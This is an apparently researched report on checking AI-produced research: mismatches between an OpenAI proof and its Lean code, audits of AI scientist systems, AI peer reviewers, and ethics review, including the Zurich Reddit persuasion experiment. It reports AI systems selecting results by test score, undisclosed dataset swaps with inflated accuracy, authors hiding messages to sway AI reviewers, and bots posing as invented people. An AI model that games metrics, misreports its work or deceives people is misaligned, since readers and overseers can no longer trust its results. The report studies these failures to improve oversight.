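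The other, larger mismatch concerns a limit on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's limit depends on the local size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The closest limit in the Lean code also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and its proof is different. Rearranging the Lean version is not enough to recover the paper's formula.

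Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for both mismatches, which took it about three minutes each. They told the model in their prompts that they suspected a bad translation, which could have made it more likely to agree. But they also compared the formulas and code by hand and reproduced the relevant lines, so readers can check the mismatches without relying on the model.

They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other proof. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

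OpenAI may well be right, but it has largely conceded the point about the paper. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked the one in the code, while mathematicians are spending weeks trying to understand the one in the paper. They could study the code instead, but it is much harder to learn from. Hindustan Times reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told a Royal Society meeting in October that AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

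### Whether a program could guarantee a faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because it would sometimes have to decide whether the text makes sense.

In one thought experiment, a textbook author has a numbered list of polynomials, pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ), with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one and defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then defines rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

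The remark is simple algebra if nₑ exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, nₑ does not exist and rₑ is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues show that when k is at least 9, no program can tell these cases apart for every polynomial on a suitable list. This would hold even for a program that could solve the *halting problem*, which asks whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question in every case.

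Lean may not catch the mistake. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. But a standard Lean function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function will give the nonexistent nₑ the value 0 and set rₑ = 1, and Lean will accept the algebra.

Bastounis and colleagues extend this example to claim that guaranteeing faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their claim concerns a program that must be right about every possible text. It doesn't show that anyone will fail to translate a particular paper, or that programs cannot become much better at translating the papers mathematicians actually write. A careful human editor who could not tell whether nₑ existed would ask the author to prove it. A program could do the same, and Lean could check the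 proof.

The mismatch in Lemma 8.6 between four derivatives and five can be found without solving an impossible problem, and GPT-6 Astra spotted it in minutes. OpenAI could ask a model to compare each lemma with the code and have mathematicians check the differences it reports. This might not catch every mistake, but it would give readers a much better idea of which parts of the paper Lean had checked.

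### What OpenAI has and has not disclosed

Lean code contains a finished argument but no record of where the ideas came from. Before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems and keeping drafts in Codex. Buckmaster told NPR he believes OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about their approach than the company admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it became public.

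On 8 September, OpenAI said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way". An outsider would need the training data and the agents' messages to test that statement, so an important question about how the agents found the proof can remain open even if the proof is correct.

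OpenAI disclosed less about its next Millennium problem. On 26 October, it announced that a model had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists compared the Lean code with the official problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The committee published the code, which is about a million lines long, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

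Other mathematicians can check the Yang–Mills code, but they cannot begin to study the written argument until OpenAI publishes it.

After the medallists criticised OpenAI in September, the company set up an independent mathematics advisory group to help it review and share new results. One member, the mathematician Martin Hairer, had signed the declaration. NPR reports that the group will not advise OpenAI on how quickly to pursue new results. The group can only advise, but it could still press the company to publish written proofs and say which parts Lean has checked.

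The group already has plenty to review. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a mathematician can begin by checking the theorem's formal statement and running the code. Without one, she must follow the argument herself or find someone who can, and OpenAI's papers have so far been hard to follow.

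## Peer review of work done by opaque systems

No program can check a whole laboratory study or machine learning experiment the way a computer can check a Lean proof. Journals and conferences therefore depend on reviewers, who usually see little more than the finished paper. When an AI scientist system has done the research, the reviewers may be the first people to read it closely. They can detect some kinds of mistakes from the text, but other kinds don't show up in the finished paper.

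### The blind submissions

Sakana AI designed the more careful of two early tests. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the company's system, The AI Scientist, in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. The system lists research ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then writes and runs code for an experiment, develops the versions that do best, drafts a paper and reviews the draft. Their study appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026).

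The team got permission from the leaders of ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and from the organisers of its 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that had not worked. The reviewers were in effect the subjects of an experiment, which the University of British Columbia's ethics committee approved. The system received only the workshop's broad theme. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage and ended up with three papers, which they did not edit. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

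One paper described a failed attempt to improve how neural networks generalise. Reviewers scored it 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two papers fell short. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three, so the organisers never carried out the final review. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could still have rejected the highest-scoring paper at that stage.

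Autoscience, the company behind Carl, submitted Carl's papers without asking permission, as an ICLR spokesperson confirmed in TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025). Three of the four papers were accepted, and AI News (2025) reports that they went to a track for very short papers. Autoscience's staff told Carl when to continue or stop, corrected its citations and formatting, and helped write part of the first paper. They also read all of its code and reran the experiments before submitting. The company later withdrew the papers to give conferences time to set rules for such submissions.

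Sakana AI and Autoscience dispute each other's results. Sakana says that reviewers on average recommended rejecting Carl's papers, and that the track was meant to be inclusive. In *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, Buntz (2025) reports Autoscience's reply that its papers passed the final review that Sakana's skipped, and that Sakana had chosen a niche workshop.

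### What acceptance shows

Sakana's workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. If three ordinary papers each had a 70 per cent chance, independently, the chance of at least one acceptance would be

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97.

One acceptance out of three is therefore no sign of unusually high quality, nor of poor quality, since three ordinary papers would get one acceptance or none about 22 per cent of the time.

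People also chose which papers to submit. Yamada and colleagues say they looked for a suitable topic, code that correctly carried out the idea, and proper formatting. Sakana AI said earlier that its staff submitted the three papers they thought were best. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told TechCrunch that the result shows "humans plus AI can be effective", and he distinguished this from AI making scientific progress alone. Sakana's researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

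Even a main conference's decision is partly luck. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, which sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They add that AI systems can generate papers cheaply, so a company could submit many and announce only the successes. They give the same warning about a stronger result, a paper by Intology's system Zochi that got into the main proceedings of a leading language-technology conference in 2025.

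Acceptance shows that an AI system can write a paper that specialists consider competent. It is much weaker evidence that the experiments happened as the paper describes, because reviewers rarely check.

### Failures that a finished paper can hide

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four hidden failures. They invented a task so that neither system could have memorised the answers. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determined whether the row was correct. The systems had to build a model to tell correct rows from incorrect ones.

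To see whether the systems would choose easy tests, Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of the task at five levels of difficulty and gave them random five-letter names. Each came with a supposed best score to date, which was higher for the easier versions. The researchers then asked the systems to pick four. The AI Scientist made 47.1 per cent of its choices from the easiest level, compared with 18.0 per cent without the scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice.

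Luo and colleagues used the noisy dataset that Undark described to test for data leakage. They reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the answers in the test data, so accuracy could not legitimately go much above 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, sometimes without disclosing this in the paper. In four of those five runs, it reported an accuracy of 97 per cent or more.

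For misuse of metrics, the researchers supplied two equally reasonable ways to score a model. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes:

score = Σ cᵢrᵢ / Σ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i, and rᵢ is 1 if the model classified that row correctly and 0 if it did not. The other score counted colours instead. By reversing answers for rows with many shapes, or many colours, the researchers could push one score below the other and see whether a system reported only the higher one. They found no evidence that either system did this deliberately. Agent Laboratory reported the shape score alone in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, even when the colour score would have looked better. The AI Scientist sometimes replaced both with measures of its own.

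The fourth experiment produced the clearest failure. Both systems try several versions of a study, and a built-in scoring step chooses which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five versions that ranked in the same order on the training data and the test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the version with the best training results had the worst test score. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist never chose the version with the worst training results. Afterwards, it did so 49 per cent of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent. The scoring steps were using the test results to choose what to report, although test results are meant to be used only to evaluate a choice already made.

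### Why the best of many runs leaves no mark

Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method, and each is really right 70 per cent of the time. It measures each one on 1,000 test cases. Chance will move each result away from 70 per cent, by a typical amount of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145.

If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 results will on average be about 1.87 times that amount too high:

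0.70 + 1.87 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.727.

With only 100 test cases, the best result would be nearly 79 per cent.

The paper then reports 72.7 per cent for a method whose true accuracy is 70 per cent. The method did score 72.7 per cent, so the statement is correct. A researcher who tried one version and got lucky would write the same sentence and publish the same code, and anyone who reran that code on the same cases would get 72.7 per cent again. The two studies differ only in the other 19 runs, and researchers do not normally describe every attempt in a paper. People also select results this way, but an AI system can try far more versions in a week.

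A reviewer with the full log can count the attempts. Without it, she can ask for a test on new cases, where the winning version would fall back to 70 per cent on average. This request is reasonable when new data are easy to collect, as they were for the coloured shapes, but not when the data come from patients whom doctors followed for ten years.

### How much logs and code help

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an auditor could detect the four failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which contained it. They asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the projects with the failure, first from the paper alone and then from the paper with its logs and code. Random guessing would be right half the time.

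| Failure | Correct from the paper alone | Correct from paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy tests | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing what to report by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did no better overall than a coin toss. It did much better with the logs and code, catching 78.3 per cent of the flawed projects, but it still wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If 100 of every 1,000 submissions to a conference had one of these failures, the model would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound papers. An editor could use these flags to decide which papers to check first, but rejecting papers because of them would be unfair.

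These figures are for one language model, and a newer model or a human specialist might do better. The researchers also had to insert some of the failures by hand, especially data leakage and misuse of metrics, and they altered the logs to match. Real failures may be harder to find. Still, no reader can recover from a paper what its author left out, so logs should help human reviewers too.

### Reviewers who already know the question

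Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, then had authors from the original teams review the agents' work. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new tabular data no longer resemble the data a model is suited to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments.

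The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the second, wrote that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and made "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no usable signal existed. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found the other paper's experiments "bizarre". The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including repairing computers that kept crashing, and had worked through large amounts of literature. But one had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on its approach after five hours.

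Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The weaknesses were visible in the papers to a reader who knew the subject. An expert can therefore judge from a paper whether its question is worthwhile and whether its evidence is broad enough for its conclusion, but not whether the best number it reports was one of 20 obtained.

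The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, although another run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The reviewers had spent months on these questions, whereas an ordinary reviewer may have a few hours and only a rough knowledge of the topic. Both papers were plainly bad and would have broken NeurIPS's page limit, so the study cannot show whether experts would notice the flaws in a more polished paper.

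### AI systems as reviewers

Conferences cannot find months of expert attention for every submission, and some now use AI for part of the reviewing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that the conference AAAI ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 submissions to its main track for 2026. In the same paper, Kim, Yoon and colleagues present the most detailed comparison of AI and human reviewers so far. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

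On average, 60.0 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper passed all three tests, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best-rated human reviewer of the same paper and 36.2 per cent for the worst-rated. Fewer of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct (86.2 per cent, against 92.3 per cent for the best-rated human), but its correct criticisms were more often important. The AI reviewers could raise only five points per paper, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine. This limit may have helped the AI reviewers, because they could leave out trivial points, though Kim and colleagues consider it a handicap.

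About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review, and most of these were correct. The AI reviewers were particularly good at reading code, which one of the scientists admitted to not doing regularly because it takes too long. However, two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two human reviewers did, so a panel of three AI reviewers would raise fewer distinct criticisms than its size suggests.

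Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured what AI reviewers miss by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some errors were changes to the text, and others were deletions of something important, such as how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of these removed a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. This suggests that an AI reviewer might not notice 19 missing runs.

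GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Nobody checked how many of the comments that matched no planted error were right, so a tool can score very well on a test like this by flagging everything. Litvak used a language model to match comments to errors and checked only some of the matches himself.

Automated reviewers can approve bad papers as well as raise false alarms. Yamada and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer and report that it predicts ICLR's decisions about as well as people do. On papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66 per cent, the same as for the human reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021. But it would have accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the human reviewers. Its balanced accuracy was still as high as theirs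 because it rejected fewer of the papers that the conference accepted. That trade-off might suit a workshop with space to fill, but a journal that expects many machine-written papers needs a reviewer that accepts fewer bad papers, even if it rejects more good ones.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI reviewers on papers written by AI systems, which neither Litvak nor Kim and colleagues did. In the Kirgis study, AI agents had to send their drafts to several reviewing tools. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, while one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight. When the reviews raised serious problems, the agents mostly added caveats. The agents' own reviewer may have had good judgment, but a reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same result.

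An AI reviewer is also opaque. Nobody can say why it objected to one passage and ignored another. This matters little when a criticism is specific and comes with evidence, because a scientist can check it against the paper. In one case that Kim and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a paper on air pollution had failed to correct for a known bias in climate models. A scientist could answer that the correction was in lines 489 to 496.

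A score, or a report that finds nothing wrong, gives an editor no specific passages to check. She has to rely on the tool's past performance, which was measured mostly on papers written by people. That record may not hold for papers written by AI systems, especially if the same model wrote and reviewed the paper and so missed the same things both times. Authors can also exploit the tools. Luo and colleagues cite a report that researchers had hidden messages in their papers to win favourable reviews from AI systems, and a study in which this worked well.

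### What journals ask authors to provide

Well before AI systems wrote whole papers, journals had to decide how much authors could withhold. In May 2024, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. The journal normally expects authors to share code central to their claims, but it accepted an outline of the method and a website where scientists could run a limited number of predictions a day. Roland Dunbrack, one of the reviewers, said he had asked for the code and not received it. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind then promised to release the code within six months. It did so that November for non-commercial use, and made the model's parameters available to academics on request.

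With the code, outsiders could run AlphaFold 3 on any proteins they chose, as often as they liked, and look for cases where it fails, although they could not learn from the code why the model predicts a particular shape. The reviewers had needed the same access before publication, when their findings could still have affected the decision to publish.

Most large publishers settled their position on AI authorship in 2023. *Nature* and *Science* announced that January that they would not accept a language model as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, took the same view in May and asked authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit. arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before review, told authors to report significant use of such tools and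 to take full responsibility for the contents. In October 2025, its computer science section also stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, after AI tools had made them easy to produce in bulk.

These rules require a person to take responsibility for an AI scientist system's paper, but that person may not have read it. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's founder, told Buntz that "sometimes we produce more papers than we can even read ourselves."

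Disclosing that a paper came from an AI system may lead reviewers to mark it down. Sakana AI asks whether reviewers should judge the science on its merits before learning this. A journal could allow that by requiring authors to tell the editor at submission and informing reviewers only after they have sent in their scores. The editor could still ask for extra records from the start.

Checklists are a way to get more detail from authors. REFORMS, which Sayash Kapoor and 18 other researchers published in *Science Advances* in 2024, has 32 questions for any study that uses machine learning. They cover where the data came from, how the authors chose the model they report, whether information from the test data could have reached the training, and which populations or settings the conclusions apply to. Several are about the failures that Luo and colleagues later provoked. But the checklist depends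 on authors knowing the answers and giving them honestly.

Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require and audit the complete logs and code for any paper that an AI scientist system produces. Code alone would not be enough, because the code for the selected run reproduces the reported result without showing the other runs. A journal that cannot audit every submission could audit a random sample and tell authors in advance that it will do so.

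## Which ethics decisions need a model's reasons

An ethics committee answers specific questions about the people who will take part in a study. It can answer most of them without a model's reasons, even though, unlike a journal, it has no logs to audit when it decides. It can use other information, such as how often the model has been wrong and who would notice an error.

### The US approval criteria

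In the United States, an ethics committee can approve a study only if the study meets all the criteria in the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human research (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). None of the six main criteria mentions how well anyone must understand a research method.

| Criterion | What the committee must find | What it needs to know about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimised risk | The design is sound and exposes nobody to unnecessary risk | Error rates, and who can catch an error before it does harm |
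| Reasonable risk | The benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge justify the risks | Independent evidence for what the model suggests, or its reasons if there is no such evidence |
| Fair selection | The researchers choose participants equitably | Error rates for each group, and what information the model uses |
| Consent | Researchers will ask each participant, or a representative, unless the rule allows an exception | What the model does to participants, and its error rates |
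| Monitoring | Where appropriate, someone will watch the data for signs of harm | The expected error rate, and the rate that should stop the study |
| Privacy | Where appropriate, the plan protects privacy and keeps data confidential | Usually neither reasons nor error rates, but what data go in, what comes out and who sees it |

Suppose an opaque model will recommend a dose of a blood thinner for each of 400 patients, and 3 per cent of its past recommendations were dangerously high. The committee should expect about 12 dangerous recommendations. If a pharmacist checks every dose and catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, about one will reach a patient. The committee doesn't need an explanation of any recommendation to compare that with the mistakes doctors make without the model.

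The same figure helps with monitoring. Suppose the pharmacist finds eight dangerous doses among the first 100 patients instead of the expected three. If the model's error rate were still 3 per cent, the chance of finding eight or more would be only about 1 per cent, so the researchers should stop and find out what has changed.

Reasons matter more when a safeguard depends on them. The pharmacist can spot a dose far outside the normal range, but she may not be able to tell whether a moderately unusual dose is a mistake or a sensible response to something in the patient's record. If the model's reasons were available and correct, she would catch more errors. Without them, the committee can ask the researchers to measure how many errors she catches, or to limit the model to doses within the normal range.

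An ethics committee may need a model's reasons to check whether the model selects trial participants fairly. *Ethical Considerations for Validating AI Tools in Clinical Trials* (Kusterbeck, 2024) reports on interviews that Alaa Youssef of Stanford and her colleagues held with 11 investigators who design trials of AI for diabetic eye disease. Some described models that developers had trained on US data and then used in poorer countries, where conditions were very different. A committee can ask for error rates from the places where the trial will run, but it can compare those rates between groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to each group. If a model favours car owners when it picks participants, and nobody has recorded car ownership, an explanation may be the only clue to the bias.

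### Consent to a method nobody can explain

The best argument for demanding reasons is based on informed consent. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, quotes the Oxford bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou, who says that informed consent "underpins respect for persons and supports individual autonomy." People can decide for themselves only if they know what they are deciding about, so the Common Rule requires researchers to give them the information a reasonable person would want. A reasonable patient might well want to know why she will get one dose rather than another. If nobody can tell her, the argument goes, her consent is not informed.

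The usual reply is that patients already consent to drugs that nobody fully understands. Kelly FitzGerald, an executive IRB chair at the US company WCG, told Kusterbeck that researchers have ethically studied drugs and devices whose mechanism was unclear at first. She concludes that explainability "may not always be necessary." A patient in an early lithium trial could learn what the doctors would give her, what had happened to earlier patients, and that nobody knew how the drug worked. The Common Rule allows for this kind of ignorance by requiring researchers, where appropriate, to tell people that a procedure may carry risks that nobody can yet foresee.

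As with a drug, participants can consent to the use of a model without an explanation of how it works, but models differ from drugs in ways that affect what participants should be told. Everyone in a simple drug trial takes the same substance, so the average result is a reasonable guide to what each person can expect. A model may treat two similar patients differently, and its error rate for people like the one signing the consent form may be much higher than its average. Developers can also change a model during a study, and the old error rate may then no longer apply.

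A model's goal matters too. One dosing model might be trained to prevent as many strokes as possible, while another gives more weight to avoiding bleeding. A patient who fears bleeding more than a stroke has good reason to care which model is used for her dose. The developers can tell her the model's goal, because they chose what to reward in training, even if they cannot explain how it arrived at her dose.

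An honest consent form for the blood thinner trial could read: "A computer program will suggest your dose. Nobody can fully explain its suggestions. In past patients, about 3 in 100 suggested doses were dangerously high. A pharmacist will check yours." This gives a patient enough information to decide whether to refuse, and probably more than a technical account of the network would. The form would be inadequate if the researchers had never tested the program on patients like her, because they would have no error rate to offer in place of an explanation. They would have to state that on the form.

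### An approved drug for a new disease

In a hypothetical protocol, a model predicts that a drug already approved for arthritis will slow a serious lung disease. The AI system Robin produced a similar suggestion for vision loss. The committee knows much about the drug's side effects from arthritis patients, though it should ask whether people with damaged lungs would tolerate the drug as well as those patients do. It can assess these risks without relying on the model, but the expected benefit depends on the model's prediction, which is the reason for trying the drug.

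Suppose the drug causes serious harm in 5 of every 1,000 patients and, if it works, spares 100 of them a serious decline. Let p be the probability that it works. If the harm and the decline are equally bad, patients can expect to gain overall when

100p > 5, or p > 0.05.

If only 2 per cent of the model's past suggestions turned out to work, the expected benefit is two patients spared for every five harmed. Now suppose the researchers test the drug in animals and it succeeds. If such tests succeed for 60 per cent of drugs that later work in people and 5 per cent of those that don't, the odds become

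(0.02 / 0.98) × (0.60 / 0.05) ≈ 0.245,

which is a probability of about 20 per cent. The expected benefit rises to 20 patients spared for every five harmed.

Committees seldom have such exact figures. They may also consider the importance of the knowledge to be gained, and they can limit the danger by starting with a few dozen patients. But the calculation shows why the animal test is more useful to them than the model's reasons. If the model's output included the explanation that the drug blocks a protein involved in scarring, a biologist could look for evidence of that in earlier research or test it. Until then, the explanation is only another unverified output of the same model. The reasons become important when no animal or laboratory test resembles the disease, because the committee then has little else on which to base its estimate of p.

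Other parts of the protocol are ordinary. Researchers can explain the drug, its known side effects and the thin evidence for it in a consent form, and doctors can watch for harm as in any trial. The trial must also meet the FDA's criteria for committee approval, which include similar protections for privacy and for people vulnerable to pressure, according to FindLaw's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2025).

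### A sensitive trait in existing records

In another invented protocol, researchers want to use hospital records to predict which patients are dependent on alcohol. Patients won't take a drug or meet a researcher, so the risks come from what the model infers about people who never discussed their drinking with the hospital. Under the Common Rule, someone is a human subject if an investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information about them. Generating a prediction attached to a patient's name therefore makes that patient a human subject, even though the patient never supplied the information and it may be false.

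Suppose that 2 per cent of 100,000 patients are dependent on alcohol, and the model correctly identifies 80 per cent of them and 95 per cent of the others. It will flag 1,600 patients who are dependent and 4,900 who are not, so about three in four of the flagged patients are flagged wrongly. A committee told only that the model is "95 per cent accurate" could badly underestimate the harm if an employer or insurer saw the list of flagged patients.

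A more accurate model would still carry this risk. If it correctly cleared 99.5 per cent of the other patients, it would label only 490 of them by mistake, and about 77 per cent of its labels would be right. Fewer people would be falsely accused, but anyone who saw the list would have much more reason to believe it, which would further expose the patients who are dependent. The most useful protections are to keep the predictions separate from names, restrict who can see them, delete them when the study ends, and bar doctors from using them in care. The committee can require all of these without knowing why the model labelled anyone.

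The researchers might instead remove the names first. The study could then be exempt from most of the Common Rule if they record the data so that nobody can readily identify the patients, do not contact them, and do not try to re-identify them. FitzGerald doubts that this standard still gives enough protection, because AI tools can combine details that were harmless separately.

A rough calculation supports her concern. Suppose a dataset gives each patient's year of birth (80 possibilities), sex (2) and district (100), which makes 16,000 combinations. If 100,000 patients are spread evenly and at random, only about 0.2 per cent will have a unique combination. Adding the month of admission makes 192,000 combinations, and about 59 per cent of patients will then have a unique one. Someone would still need another source to identify them by name, but AI makes searching for one much easier. The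 Common Rule requires federal agencies to reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years, in consultation with experts on re-identification.

If the researchers keep the names, they can ask the committee to waive consent. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady explain in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that trials using identifiable health data can qualify for a waiver if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the research would not be practical without the waiver. The model's reasons would become relevant if the researchers planned to phone patients on the list and offer treatment. Patients will ask why they were called, so the researchers should have an answer or a separate assessment by a doctor before they call.

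### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A study in which a language model talks to people is harder to review because nobody can write the model's replies in advance. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran one between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their mind. The researchers did not tell the forum's users or moderators about the experiment until it was over.

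*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft of the results, describes how the researchers randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies came from models given only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's past posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a model compared them in a knockout tournament. An account that appeared to belong to a person then posted the winning draft.

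The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that were still on the forum. The personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, the generic ones 17 per cent and the third group 9 per cent, compared with a human baseline of 3 per cent. These figures are less informative than they look because the researchers had to leave out more than half of the posts, which people may have deleted for reasons connected with the replies.

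### What the committee approved and the researchers changed

The ethics committee of Zurich's arts and social sciences faculty had reviewed a larger project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. According to Ho, the Reddit study was one of four in that project. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not legally binding.

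The researchers later said the committee had approved their approach and accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. They argued that people behave differently when they know about an attempt to persuade them, so a study with consent could not show what a hostile user of the same technology might achieve. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, which the committee had in effect told them to follow. The forum's moderators said they would have refused permission.

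The researchers also changed their plan without consulting the committee again. The forum's moderators report in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments and specially trained models. The researchers cited a provision for group applications, which allows applications before the details of each study are settled.

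The *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the University of Zurich faculty's current guide, came out after the experiment and still has such a provision. A group application can last up to four years. Researchers need to apply again only if a change to the plan turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they are responsible for checking this. Under the Common Rule, researchers must report proposed changes and wait for approval, unless they need to act at once to remove a hazard. Some flexibility is sensible for conversational studies, since every new prompt is in some sense a change, but the Zurich rule leaves researchers to judge whether their own change is important, which is the judgment that went wrong in the experiment.

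### What followed

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum's users on 26 April. Their post lists some of the invented identities in the model's comments, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment was written as if by a man whom an older woman had targeted when he was 15.

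Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). She denied that secretly manipulating people could be low-risk. The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was making legal demands. By 30 April, the researchers had decided not to publish, and the committee had promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before experiments. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that the researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

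### What a committee needed to know

A US committee could not have treated this study as exempt. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments on behaviour, but not if researchers deceive people who have not agreed in advance to be misled. The committee would have had to decide whether to waive consent.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, describes a similar decision in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would have asked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether another method could answer the question, whether the knowledge was worth it, and whether participants would learn the truth as soon as possible and could withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers need a school's permission to work with its pupils. She thinks that posing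 as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, but admits she might not have foreseen it.

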